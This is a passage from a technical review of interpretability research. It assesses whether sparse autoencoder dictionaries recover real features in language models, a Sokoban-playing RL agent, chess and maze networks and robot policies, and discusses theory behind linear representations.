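The evaluation used four measures: explained variance, readability, sparse probing and causal editing. Sparse probing tests how well the single best atom predicts a labelled property, such as the language of a text. Guessing scores 0.5. Causal editing swaps some of the weights in one word's code with those in another's. For example, a successful edit changes the model's answer for the country Paris is in to Japan, but leaves its answer for the language spoken there as French.

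For BatchTopK SAEs with an average of 160 active atoms, the baselines' best readability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained SAEs.

| SAE | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-Frozen Decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen Decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen Encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

No single baseline matches the trained SAE on everything. The Frozen Decoder comes closest on probing and the Soft-Frozen Decoder on editing. Across the models and layers tested, the fully trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons.

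The Soft-Frozen Decoder is also less random than its name suggests. Each atom must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 to its starting direction, which lets it turn by up to 37 degrees. An atom that starts at right angles to a feature can therefore reach a similarity of 0.6 to it. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the atoms have almost no chance of coming within the 0.8 limit of an arbitrary feature, but partial alignment could still help. A stricter limit of 0.95 allows a similarity of only about 0.31 to such a feature. Under that limit, the editing score fell to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64, so most of the performance remained even with this small amount of learning.

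A simpler explanation for the Frozen Decoder's good probing score is that probing and readability depend on when an atom is active, which the encoder determines, and not on where the atom points. An encoder can learn to detect French text even if the matching atom points in a random direction. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that the network represents French along that atom's direction.

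Dictionary size also matters, because among tens of thousands of atoms some will match almost any label by chance. In *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, Enkhbayar (2025) guards against this by giving each atom an artificial copy that is correlated with the other atoms in the same way but carries no extra information about the label. An atom counts only if it predicts the label better than its copy by a margin that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 10%. Of the 512 most active atoms in a Pythia-70M SAE, 129 passed this test for film-review sentiment. Enkhbayar treats the rest as noise or spurious correlations, but they may represent something other than sentiment.

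All three baselines learn something from a trained model's activations, so their performance is not evidence that Gemma lacks sparse, linear features. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the measures rather than of SAEs.

### How reliable the benchmarks are

Small differences on these measures can be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) ran the same SAE through SAEBench, the standard set of tests, five times with different random seeds. On the one-atom probing test, two single runs had to differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and the gap between 0.69 and 0.72 is just below that. For readability the threshold was 0.016, so the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is probably real. The editing test gives very similar scores when repeated on one SAE, but the scores of Korznikov and colleagues varied by 0.04 to 0.05 between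 training runs, far more than the gap of 0.01.

Chanin also checked three kinds of test on artificial data with 16,384 known features. Scores on one-atom probing had a rank correlation of 0.70 with how closely the atoms matched the true directions. With 16 atoms per probe, nearly every trained SAE scored above 0.99 on detecting single features, although the average match between atoms and features ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Probing scores this close to the maximum can't be used to distinguish good dictionaries from mediocre ones.

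Two other tests did worse. One measures how well removing atoms corrects a biased classifier, and a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs on it. The other measures whether removing atoms damages one classifier without harming related ones, and its scores fell as SAEs trained for longer. Chanin recommends abandoning both tests. A tie between a trained SAE and a random baseline may therefore mean only that the test is too weak to distinguish them.

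### Steering

An atom's label describes more than a correlation if increasing the atom's weight makes the model write about the topic that activates it. In 2025, *AxBench* compared ways of steering Gemma models toward a chosen topic and found that SAEs did worse than both prompting and retraining.

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) dispute that result in *Steering LLMs?* and trace much of the poor performance to how researchers chose and labelled the atoms. They used posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag their posts by topic. For each tag, they looked for atoms that were active unusually often in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches from each site and tuned the steering strength for each atom separately. On several sites, steering was nearly as effective as LoRA, a form of retraining that takes little compute, but it remained less effective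 than prompting.

Their method included a filter that estimated each atom's effect on the model's output. Removing this filter made little difference, so atoms chosen only by what activated them usually had the matching effect. This is good evidence that some labels are correct, but it covers only a small, carefully selected part of dictionaries with about 131,000 atoms. The comparison was with other steering methods and randomly chosen atoms, not with partly random SAEs, so the paper answers *AxBench* but leaves the challenge from Korznikov and colleagues open.

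### Agreement between random seeds

SAE training starts from random weights. If an SAE's atoms were the network's features, different random starts should lead to the same atoms. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on identical data in the same order, changing only the seed. They paired the atoms of the two SAEs one to one and counted a match when cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the atoms and their encoder weights. The match rate was 42% for SAEs with about 32,000 atoms trained on Pythia-160M, and 30% for SAEs with about 131,000 atoms trained on Llama 3 8B. With nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's atoms had no match in any other run.

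Unmatched atoms were less readable on average, but some had excellent descriptions, so readability does not show that an atom will appear again. Agreement fell as Paulo and Belrose enlarged the dictionary or allowed more active atoms, and it rose with longer training. Agreement was higher among SAEs with an L1 penalty than among TopK SAEs.

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) scaled its experiment up to 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 atoms. About 52% of atoms reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% in at most 5% of them. Unstable atoms were active less often and tended to respond to punctuation or word fragments. Removing them did little harm to reconstruction or to the model's predictions, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable atoms as stable ones.

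Unstable atoms rarely reappeared from one run to another, but they occupied a similar subspace across runs. In each run, they lay mainly in a subspace with about 60% as many effective dimensions as the layer. The main directions of one run's subspace described the unstable atoms of other runs almost as well as those of its own run. Even a random subspace of that size would capture much of any set of vectors, so the small difference in fit is more informative than the amount captured. It suggests that many SAEs find the same region and divide it up differently.

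Gerasimov and colleagues also repeated the experiment on an untrained GPT-2. The share of atoms that were stable across seeds fell sharply, although readability scores could stay high. Comparing seeds therefore revealed a failure that readability scores did not.

Stability also has limits as evidence. On the trained GPT-2, an SAE with an L1 penalty had 81% stable atoms and almost no unstable ones, but it explained 83% of the variance, compared with 89% for TopK. Stability thus depends on the SAE as well as the network. Stable results can also be wrong. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation in the data, returns essentially the same directions every time, whether or not they are features.

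### When a dictionary is unique

Theory can say when there is only one answer to find. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026), each activation is exactly $h = Az$, where the columns of $A$ are the $M$ true directions and at most $K$ of the weights in $z$ are non-zero. The directions must satisfy, for some constant $\gamma > 0$,

$$\lVert Av \rVert_2 \ge \gamma \lVert v \rVert_2 \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ non-zero entries.}$$

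This rules out any group of $2K$ directions that can cancel one another. If two codes $z$ and $z'$, each with at most $K$ non-zero entries, gave the same activation, their difference would have at most $2K$ non-zero entries and $A(z - z')$ would be zero. The inequality then forces $z = z'$, so each activation has at most one code this sparse.

For the directions themselves to be unique, every set of $K$ features must also occur together in enough different proportions to fill the $K$-dimensional space they span. Peng and colleagues prove that no other dictionary of $M$ atoms can then reconstruct every activation exactly with at most $K$ atoms active at once. Any smaller dictionary must use at least $2K$ atoms on some inputs.

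The three directions on the clock face illustrate the difference. If only one feature is ever present, every activation lies on one of three rays, and the atoms of a three-atom dictionary with one active at a time must point along those rays. If two features can be present at once, the activations can fill the plane. Turning all three atoms by 10 degrees then gives a different dictionary that still reconstructs every activation with at most two atoms. The inequality fails here because $2K = 4$, which allows a combination of all three directions to sum to zero.

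Something similar may explain the unstable atoms in GPT-2. Gerasimov and colleagues built artificial data with 80 features spread over 32 dimensions and another 20 confined to a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 in nearly every run, but the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. The SAEs could locate the plane but divided it differently from run to run. Crowding in a small subspace can therefore cause instability, but this experiment doesn't show that it causes all of the instability in a real model.

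Trained networks can't literally meet the richness condition, because with 3,200 features and 20 active at once, there are more than $10^{51}$ sets of active features to cover. Nobody knows $M$ or $K$ for a real network, and SAEs never reconstruct perfectly.

Peng and colleagues therefore prove a second result for dictionaries that are too small and only approximately correct. If the SAE uses the right sparsity and no feature always accompanies another, a dictionary of $m$ atoms recovers every feature that is common enough compared with the combined frequency of all features beyond the $m$ most common. If the frequency of the $i$-th most common feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of features guaranteed to be recovered grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, so quadrupling the dictionary size doubles that number. In simulations, SAEs recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees.

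The theory predicts that atoms in small dictionaries should also appear in larger ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that represent a whole text as one vector. About 70% of the atoms in 4,096-atom dictionaries had a match in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 atoms. When dictionaries were trained on different collections of text, 26% to 59% of atoms matched, compared with at most 15% for principal components. These results fit the linear representation hypothesis, but the theorem assumes that hypothesis, so it cannot prove it.

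Dictionaries also recovered common features best in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data, and common atoms were generally more stable across random seeds. Dictionaries are therefore least reliable for rare features, which matter most for superposition.

A dictionary can misrepresent a network's features even when training finds the optimum. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that in an optimal dictionary with an L1 penalty, no atom is active only when another atom is active. Suppose a network represents both base64, a way of writing computer data as text, and the digits within it. The digits feature is present only when the base64 feature is, so the dictionary cannot have an atom matching each feature. It may instead split base64 into several narrower atoms. A missing general atom is therefore not evidence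 that the network lacks the general feature.

Peng and colleagues saw a related effect with words beginning with "a". The general atom became worse at detecting them as the dictionary grew, then improved in the largest dictionaries. When they let the smaller SAEs use as many active atoms as the largest ones, the dip disappeared. In this case the sparsity setting appears to have caused the splitting.

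### Four checks

These results suggest four checks for any claim that a dictionary has found a network's features.

To test whether a result depends on anything the network learned, researchers can train the same SAE on the same architecture with random weights. Outside language, they have run this untrained-network control on chess transformers and protein models. Korznikov and colleagues instead kept the trained network and randomised the SAE, using CLIP, a vision network trained to match images with captions. Judging by eye, they found that some trained atoms in two layers responded to clearer concepts than random atoms did, while many in two other layers were as ambiguous as the random ones.

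Comparing a dictionary with single neurons and linear probes tests whether the dictionary was needed. If individual neurons are as readable as the SAE's atoms, the SAE's success is not evidence of superposition. For language models, Chanin cites work in which linear probes outperformed probes on SAE atoms in several difficult settings. Outside language, Gorton compared SAE atoms with single neurons in InceptionV1.

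Comparing dictionaries trained with different random seeds shows whether the atoms depend on the initialization. The atoms can change while the subspace they span stays the same, so both need checking. Gerasimov and colleagues note that in vision, Fel and colleagues' *Archetypal SAE* (2025) addresses this instability by tying atoms to points in the data. Researchers have also run seed comparisons on the states of recurrent models.

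A causal test changes an atom's weight, runs the rest of the network and checks whether the output changes as the atom's label predicts. Making the same change with a partly random SAE provides a useful comparison. Outside ordinary transformers, the atoms in Young's *WriteSAE* suit this test because each can replace a single addition to a recurrent layer's memory.

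## Are single units enough in agents trained by reinforcement learning?

A dictionary is worth fitting only if single neurons or channels do not already show a network's features clearly. In the Sokoban-playing agent, which was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error guided by reward), single channels mostly do show the features clearly. Researchers have compared these channels directly with SAE atoms and linear probes.

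### The Sokoban agent

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) trained the agent using DeepMind's design. The agent has 1.29 million parameters and three recurrent layers. Each layer has 32 channels, so it holds 32 numbers for every square of a 10-by-10 board, and it carries these numbers from one step to the next. A layer updates each square from the 3-by-3 block around it, using the same weights everywhere on the board. The three layers run three times before each move.

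Training lasted two billion steps on 900,000 levels with four boxes each. The agent lost 0.1 points per step, gained 1 for pushing a box onto a target, lost 1 for pushing a box off, and gained 10 for finishing the level. By the end it solved 99.3% of ordinary test levels and 76.6% of a harder set.

The researchers then trained a separate TopK SAE for each layer on the 32 numbers at each square. They tried dictionaries of 512 to 2,048 atoms with 4 to 16 active at once, and kept SAEs that explained more than 90% of the variance and had atoms they could interpret by eye. For each property they recognised, they measured how well an atom detected it and how well a single channel did. For the agent's next move, they also tested a linear probe on all the channels. The F1 score in the table combines precision (the share of detections that are correct) with recall (the share of true cases detected).

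| Property of the square or next move | Single channel | SAE atom | Probe on all channels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent moves left next | 85.1 | 76.2 | 85.0 |
| Agent moves right next | 91.7 | 85.8 | 92.2 |
| Agent moves down next | 88.7 | 87.6 | 91.9 |
| Target | 97.8 | 98.0 | |
| Unsolved target or box | 92.8 | 90.7 | |
| Solved target | 93.0 | 91.6 | |

The channel's score for down moves combines a precision of 98.4% and a recall of 80.8%. Across the four directions of movement, atoms scored 5.9% lower than channels on average. The probe scored about the same as the best channel for left and right moves and about three points higher for down moves. Every interpretable atom that Taufeeque and colleagues found had a matching channel.

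The problem with the atom for left moves was that it missed more than a third of them, although it was correct 96.1% of the time when it was active. Other atoms may have covered the missed moves, as happens when an SAE splits one feature into several. The channel was more balanced, with precision and recall both near 85%.

One channel appears twice in the table, with positive values on unsolved targets and boxes and negative values on solved targets. The toy model of superposition uses this arrangement for two features that never occur together, and the SAE separated the positive and negative values into two atoms. One could also treat the channel as representing a single property, whether a target is solved, with zero for squares where that property does not apply. In either case, a researcher who looks only at positive values would miss that the channel also marks solved targets.

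### Path channels

The comparison above covers only a few properties. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) inspected all 96 channels of the same agent by hand and grouped them as follows.

| What the channels represent | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Future movement of boxes in one direction | 20 |
| Future movement of the agent in one direction | 10 |
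| Future movement in several directions | 29 |
| The agent's next move | 8 |
| Mainly targets, sometimes boxes or the agent | 8 |
| No clear meaning | 21 |

The first three groups are the path channels. Suppose the agent is going to push a box down twice and then right twice. A "down" channel is active on the two squares from which the box will move down, and a "right" channel on the two squares from which it will move right. One can read the plan from these channels like arrows drawn on the board.

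Some path channels represent roughly the next 10 moves, and others represent moves 10 to 50 steps ahead. This lets the agent represent two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions. A long-term channel represents the second push until the first is over, and then a short-term channel activates for it.

The agent builds a plan in several stages, which the researchers traced through its weights:

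1. The input layers activate path channels next to the boxes, the targets and the agent.
2. The recurrent weights copy this activity to the next square in the channel's direction. Paths grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. Weaker weights pass activity into a channel for another direction, so paths mostly turn when they cannot continue straight.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a path also spread these negative values back along it, which erases a dead end and lets another route develop.
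4. If two directions compete on one square, their short-term channels inhibit each other until only the stronger one remains.

Eight other channels pick out the direction at the agent's own square and spread it across the board, where the output layers use it to choose the move.

Several experiments support this account. In one, the researchers erased the information a group of channels had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. Erasing the 59 path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels, to match the size of the other group, still reduced it by 41.3%.

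Taufeeque and colleagues also tried to change the agent's move by editing channels. Edits to the box channels succeeded in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for edits along the directions of the 2024 probes. The gap was much larger for the agent's own movement, where channel edits succeeded in 53.2% of cases and probe edits in 20.7%. They explain that the probes also gave weight to channels that correlate with the plan but do not affect the move. A probe can therefore predict as well as a channel but be less reliable for identifying what the network uses.

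The account also led to a fix for a problem on boards larger than those used in training, where path activity faded before it connected a distant box to its target. Multiplying the recurrent weights by 1.2 let the network solve a family of zigzag levels up to 25 by 25 squares, whereas the original failed above 15 by 15.

However, single channels do not explain everything. Half of the channels either mix directions or have no clear meaning. The researchers tried to predict each channel's activity from 17 known properties of a square. The predictions correlated with the true activity at 0.66 for the box channels, explaining less than half of the variance, and at 0.48 for the mixed channels. The researchers consider these figures lower bounds because yes-or-no properties cannot describe a plan that is still forming. The account also doesn't explain how the agent decides when to switch from one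 box to another.

The result held in four other agents trained from different random seeds. An automatic version of the labelling found 28 to 36 planning channels in each, compared with 38 in the original agent, and the weights that extend paths had a similar pattern.

### Why single channels work in this agent

The agent is small, needs few features, has a spatial layout, and learned from reward. Any of these could explain why a dictionary adds so little.

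The small number of features could well explain why single units are enough in this agent. Each layer has 32 channels, and there are only 17 properties, five visible on a square and twelve about upcoming moves. The toy model predicts no superposition when each feature can have its own dimension. This agent even has room for copies, since it uses 20 channels for four directions of box movement. The copies are useful because each convolution moves information by only one square, so a plan spreads faster when several layers hold it.

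The spatial layout keeps the number of features low. The playable area has up to 64 squares and a box can move in four directions, so there are up to 256 combinations of square and direction. A network that described the whole board with a single vector might need a separate feature for each combination. The Sokoban agent needs only four channels, because the location of the activity on the grid identifies the square.

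Having few features does not guarantee that each one lines up with a channel. Twenty features could lie at right angles to one another and still spread across all 32 channels. The recurrent layers favour alignment because they apply their nonlinear functions to each channel separately. The agent's two input layers have no nonlinear function, so nothing makes their individual channels meaningful. To interpret these layers, Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied their weights with those of the next layer and examined the combined effect. The input and recurrent layers belong to the same agent, with the same data and reward, so this difference comes from the architecture.

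Small size is a weaker explanation, because a smaller network has fewer dimensions and should need more superposition to represent the same features. Size could matter only indirectly, if small agents learn fewer features.

Nobody has isolated the effect of reinforcement learning. Doing so would require training the same network to copy recorded Sokoban solutions and inspecting its channels in the same way. A network can lack superposition without being trained on reward, since Bereska and colleagues found none in small transformers that reverse and sort sequences. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a convolutional network without recurrence on the same game and reward. A linear probe predicted its future box movements with an F1 score of 84.5%, but the probe combined activations from every layer, so the score does not show whether single channels carry the plan.

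### Chess networks

Chess involves many more concepts than Sokoban, and its networks are larger. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues, 2021) studies a network with 20 main layers, each with 256 channels for each of the 64 squares, or 16,384 numbers per layer. The network learned from games against itself, in which a search program used it to choose the moves. It was trained to predict the search results and the outcome of the game. This counts as reinforcement learning, but each weight update trains the network to make a prediction, as in a language model. The Sokoban agent's updates instead made moves more likely when they led to more reward than expected.

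McGrath and colleagues defined human chess concepts as functions of the position. Some were simple, such as whether a player has both bishops. Others, such as king safety, came from the evaluation code of the chess engine Stockfish. For each concept, layer and stage of training, they fitted a linear probe to up to 100,000 positions from human games, with an L1 penalty to keep the probe sparse. As controls, they fitted probes to the raw board input and to random target values.

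The probes predicted many concepts better from the network's layers than from the input. Many of the concepts emerged at about the same point early in training, so the structure of an untrained network cannot explain them. The results support the weak claim that some concepts correspond to directions, but they provide little evidence about single units because each probe covers the whole board. Mobility, for example, depends on the pieces on many squares. Even if one channel marked the mobile pieces perfectly, the probe would have to add up that channel's values across the board. McGrath and colleagues also point out that their probes measure correlation, not causation.

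In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) fit dictionaries to an older convolutional version of Leela Chess Zero to find atoms related to planning. Each training example paired a starting position with a later one, from either the line of play the network preferred or a worse line. The training loss pushed one group of atoms to be the same for both kinds of line and the other group to differ between them.

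The dictionary had 2,048 atoms for 256-dimensional activations. On average 73 atoms were active, and they explained 81% of the variance. This is a poor fit for so many active atoms, since the DINOv2 dictionary that Fel and colleagues trained did better with about 8. Chess activations may be less sparse, or this SAE may not have trained well. Poupart says that getting good SAEs was difficult.

A linear classifier on all the atoms could barely tell good lines of play from bad ones. Its F1 score was 0.578, while guessing between two equally common classes would give about 0.5. The atoms meant to capture the difference scored 0.566 and the shared atoms 0.537, although the paper says the shared atoms did better. Poupart shows hand-picked atoms that seem to respond to the protection of pieces and to threats from a rook. Other atoms responded to a single square or line of play, so they are closer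 to entries in a lookup table than to concepts. The paper doesn't compare the atoms with single channels, so it doesn't show that interpreting Leela requires a dictionary.

Recent versions of Leela are transformers, which lets researchers check whether the spatial layout matters without convolution. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) builds on earlier work by Jenner and colleagues and studies a version with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. Cruz gave the network puzzles with a known best line and used linear probes to predict the squares to which pieces would later move. Accuracy fell for more distant moves, and for the seventh move, counting both players' moves, it was low but still higher than with the same probe on a random network.

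Cruz also replaced the activation at one square with the activation from a slightly altered position. Doing this at the destination of the third or fifth move (the player's own second or third) often made the network less likely to choose the correct first move. Leela, like the Sokoban agent, thus stores information about a future move at the square where the move will end. But because this experiment replaces the whole activation at a square, it doesn't show which units or directions matter there.

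### Maze-solving transformers

The maze-solving transformers in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks* (Spies, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) were trained like ordinary language models, not from reward. They learned to predict the next token of a text that lists the open connections between cells, the start, the goal and then the shortest path. Maze-solving transformers often appear alongside game-playing agents in this literature, and these are useful here because they solve a spatial task without a spatial layout.

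The researchers studied two models, nicknamed Terry and Stan. Each has about 19 million parameters and a residual stream with 512 dimensions. Terry solved 94.3% of mazes and Stan solved 96.6%. They differ mainly in how they represent the order of tokens. Stan learns a vector for each position in the text, while Terry uses rotary embeddings, which encode the distance between tokens inside the attention calculation. A semicolon follows each connection in the text, and the first layer gathers information about the connection at that semicolon.

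Spies and colleagues trained SAEs with 2,048 atoms on the residual stream after the first layer. Replacing the activations with the SAEs' reconstructions did not change how the models behaved. They then fitted decision trees to find which atoms indicated that each connection was present. Each connection had its own atom in Terry and two atoms in Stan, one specific to that connection and one shared by all connections.

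Two further tests suggest that these atoms match something in the network. First, the researchers calculated from the weights, without using the SAE, what Stan's first attention heads should write for each connection. The results closely matched the atoms once the researchers allowed for Stan's two-part code. Second, they edited the atoms. Turning on an atom in Terry could make the model draw a path through a wall, as if the connection were open. Turning atoms on worked better than turning them off. In Stan, adding a connection worked in 35% of cases, while removing one never worked because the unedited mazes already contained more connections than Stan could handle.

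A 7-by-7 grid has only 84 possible connections between neighbouring cells, so each could have its own direction at right angles to the others in a 512-dimensional space. The SAEs' success is therefore not evidence of superposition. They may still have been useful, because features in a residual stream need not line up with single neurons. A dictionary can help find the features' directions even if there are fewer features than dimensions.

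Spies and colleagues argue that SAEs are also better than linear probes for this purpose. Earlier attempts to edit maze models with probes had failed, and they suggest this was because the probe for a connection also picked up the atom that all connections share. Those attempts used other models, so this is not a direct comparison, and they report no test of single neurons.

### Robot policies

Vision-language-action policies take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies* (Jin, Chatterjee et al., 2026) applied SAEs to two of them, OpenVLA and π0.5. Both started from models pretrained on images and text and then learned by imitating demonstrations, so we can't use them to learn how reinforcement learning affects features. Some of their features may also come from the pretraining. They are still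 a strict test of a dictionary, because each movement changes what the robot sees next and small errors can accumulate.

OpenVLA failed this test in most layers. Jin and colleagues replaced the activations in one layer with the SAE's reconstructions while the policy controlled a simulated robot arm. In layer 16, the reconstructions explained 99.9% of the variance, but the success rate fell from 68% to zero. The best result was 34.8%, in the last layer they tested. OpenVLA outputs each movement as seven tokens, each with 256 possible values, so a small error can change the movement. In failed attempts, the arm usually stopped moving and did not start again because the policy kept receiving the same image.

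The other policy, π0.5, outputs continuous movements and succeeded at least 95% of the time when reconstructions replaced its activations. But its dictionaries had only as many atoms as the activations had dimensions, 2,048 in the part that processes images and text and 1,024 in the part that produces movements. Dictionaries of this size do not depend on the network having more features than dimensions, so their success is not evidence for or against superposition.

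To find atoms that affect behaviour, the researchers first looked for key moments in the arm's path, such as grasping or releasing an object. An algorithm picked the fewest points that could be joined by straight lines without straying far from the true path. They grouped similar moments within each task and ranked the atoms by how closely their activity rose or fell at those moments. They then changed one atom at a time:

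$$h' = h + (\alpha - 1)\,z_i\,a_i$$

Setting $\alpha$ to 0 removes atom $i$, and values above 1 strengthen it. The rest of the activation, including the part that the SAE did not reconstruct, stays the same. The table gives the average success rate after removing single atoms.

| Part of the policy | No change | Top-ranked atoms removed | Random atoms removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 68.0% | 48.8% | 68.7% |
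| π0.5, images and text (four layers) | about 97% | 94.2% to 96.0% | 95.8% to 96.3% |
| π0.5, movement (four layers) | 96.4% | 0% to 15.2% | 73.0% to 95.7% |

In OpenVLA, removing the atoms whose activity changed at key moments reduced success by 19 points, while removing those with the highest average activity reduced it by only about 4. In the movement part of π0.5, ranking atoms by either measure found ones whose removal stopped the robot from completing almost any task. The π0.5 result is weaker evidence that the atoms are features, because removing a very active atom changes the activation a lot whatever the atom represents. In both OpenVLA and this part of π0.5, removing atoms selected for one task also harmed other tasks about as much.

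Some edits had a more specific effect. Strengthening one atom by half made the robot lift a bowl 6.1 cm higher on average, and strengthening another in a different task added 7.2 cm, with no failures in 50 trials. The first atom came from the random sample, not the ranking. Methods other than SAEs can also find such controls. Jin and colleagues cite work by Häon and colleagues that used directions from the network's feedforward layers to study the speed and height of a robot's arm.

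When a real robot was told to approach either the red or the yellow chips, weakening selected atoms in a late layer left its arm farther from the correct chips. The effects in earlier layers were noisier. The researchers limited the strength of these edits because stronger ones could cause large, dangerous movements.

Jin and colleagues describe concurrent work by Swann and colleagues, who trained a classifier to sort a robot policy's atoms into general and memorised ones, using statistics on when the atoms are active. Swann and colleagues labelled the atoms by comparing their activity with video of the robot. Jin and colleagues object that an atom can be active during a movement without causing it. Separating general from memorised atoms would also be useful for Leela, where some of Poupart's atoms responded to only one line of play.

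## Do features lie along straight directions?

A single channel, a linear probe and an SAE atom all correspond to directions in the space of activations. Comparing them in a Sokoban or chess network can show which direction works best, but not whether the network's features lie along directions at all. When researchers say that a network represents something linearly, they may mean any of three claims:

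- Readout: a linear probe can predict the property from the activation.
- Steering: adding a fixed vector to the activation changes the model's behaviour as if the property had changed.
- Sparse sum: the whole activation is a weighted sum of a few nearly orthogonal directions, one for each feature present.

A dictionary needs the sparse sum, and the other two claims do not imply it. Suppose a network stores two properties, $A$ and $B$, each equal to $1$ or $-1$, in a single number:

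$$h = A + \tfrac12 B$$

The four combinations of $A$ and $B$ give $h$ values of 1.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. $h$ always has the same sign as $A$, so a linear probe can recover $A$ perfectly. Subtracting 2 from $h$ changes $A$ from $1$ to $-1$ and leaves $B$ unchanged, so steering works too. But both properties lie along the same line, and no linear probe can recover $B$, because $B$ alternates between $-1$ and $1$ as $h$ increases.

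An SAE with one atom pointing up the line and one pointing down would reconstruct every activation exactly, with one atom active at a time. A researcher would correctly label the atoms "$A$ is $1$" and "$A$ is $-1$" but could easily miss $B$, because $B$ affects only the size of the weight, and in opposite ways for the two atoms. A weight of 1.5 means that $B$ is $1$ if the upward atom is active and $-1$ if the downward one is.

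Being able to read a feature along a direction also doesn't imply that editing along that direction will steer the network, as the failed edits along probe directions in the Sokoban agent showed. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, therefore separate the claim that a network represents a property linearly from the claim that it uses that representation. They argue that each claim can be tested only for a particular model, layer, property and set of inputs.

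Whether a linear probe succeeds can depend on which property it is trained to detect. The survey describes a transformer trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a disc was black or white were right only 62% to 75% of the time, while probes for whether the disc belonged to the player about to move reached 99%. A failed probe may therefore mean that the researcher looked for the wrong property.

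### Why training might produce linear features

The main theoretical argument starts from the output of a language model. Let $f(x)$ be the last activation for a context $x$, and let $g(y)$ be the vector the model has learned for a possible next token $y$. The model turns their inner products into probabilities with a function called softmax:

$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y))}{\sum_{y'}\exp(f(x)\cdot g(y'))}$$

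In the ratio of two probabilities, the sum cancels:

$$\log\frac{p(\text{king}\mid x)}{p(\text{queen}\mid x)}=f(x)\cdot\big(g(\text{king})-g(\text{queen})\big)$$

Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, treat each token as a combination of yes-or-no concepts, such as royal and male. A context settles some concepts and leaves others open. Suppose that whenever gender is open, the odds of male to female are the same for royals as for everyone else. Then king minus queen and man minus woman have the same inner product with $f(x)$ for every context $x$ that leaves gender open. The two differences must therefore be equal, except for any component orthogonal to all of these $f(x)$.

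Real text rarely has such constant odds, so Jiang and colleagues add a second argument, which uses contexts that determine the gender. After a sentence about a woman, "king" should have a probability near zero, which requires a large negative inner product. Many vectors would achieve this, but with the context vectors fixed, learning the difference between "king" and "queen" is a two-class classification problem, and gradient descent is known to converge on the direction that separates the classes by the widest margin. That direction is the same for every pair of words that differ only in gender, so the difference vectors are parallel. The proof covers a simplified loss for one concept at a time.

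In simulations with three to seven concepts, the differences for a given concept had an average cosine similarity of at least 0.97. Llama 2 showed the same pattern more weakly. In the simulated models, each context had its own learned vector, with no attention, recurrence or hidden layers. The argument depends on the architecture only through the $f(x)$ it computes, so it applies to Mamba as well as to transformers.

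However, the argument covers only the last activation. Lee and colleagues point out in their survey that probes and steering tend to work best in the middle layers, where researchers often train SAEs, and that nobody has explained why. The argument also concerns individual concepts, so it gives a reason to expect readout and steering but does not show that an activation is a sparse sum. In the main simulations, the activation had as many dimensions as there were concepts, so the network did not need superposition.

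The training data also matter. Lee and colleagues describe work by Merullo and colleagues on two transformer language models, GPT-J and OLMo 7B. A linear map could take the activation for a country to the activation for its capital, but no linear map worked for companies and their chief executives. Linear maps tended to work for pairs that often appeared together in the training text.

### Does the argument reach other training objectives?

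An older theorem helps to answer this. Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, consider any two models that use the softmax formula and assign the same probabilities. The log ratios must then agree for every pair of options. With enough different pairs, these equations force the activations of one model to be a linear transformation of the other's:

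$$f'(x) = M f(x)$$

where $M$ is an invertible matrix. If a linear probe can read a property in one model, another probe can read it in the other. A sparse sum in one model also becomes a sparse sum in the other, with the same weights and with each direction $a_i$ replaced by $M a_i$. But $M$ can change the angles between directions, so near-orthogonality need not carry over. The theorem also doesn't say that either model has linear features to begin with.

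The theorem requires more options than the activation has dimensions. This condition separates the models in a way that their architectures do not:

| Training objective | Softmax over inner products? | More options than dimensions? |
|---|---|---|
| Next token (Llama 3 8B) | Yes | Yes: over 128,000 tokens, 4,096 dimensions |
| Hidden words (BERT, an early language model) | Yes | Yes |
| Hidden amino acids (ESM-2) | Yes | No: 20 standard amino acids |
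| Next DNA base (Evo 2) | Yes | No: 4 bases |
| Image labels (ResNet-18) | Yes | Yes: 1,000 classes, 512 dimensions |
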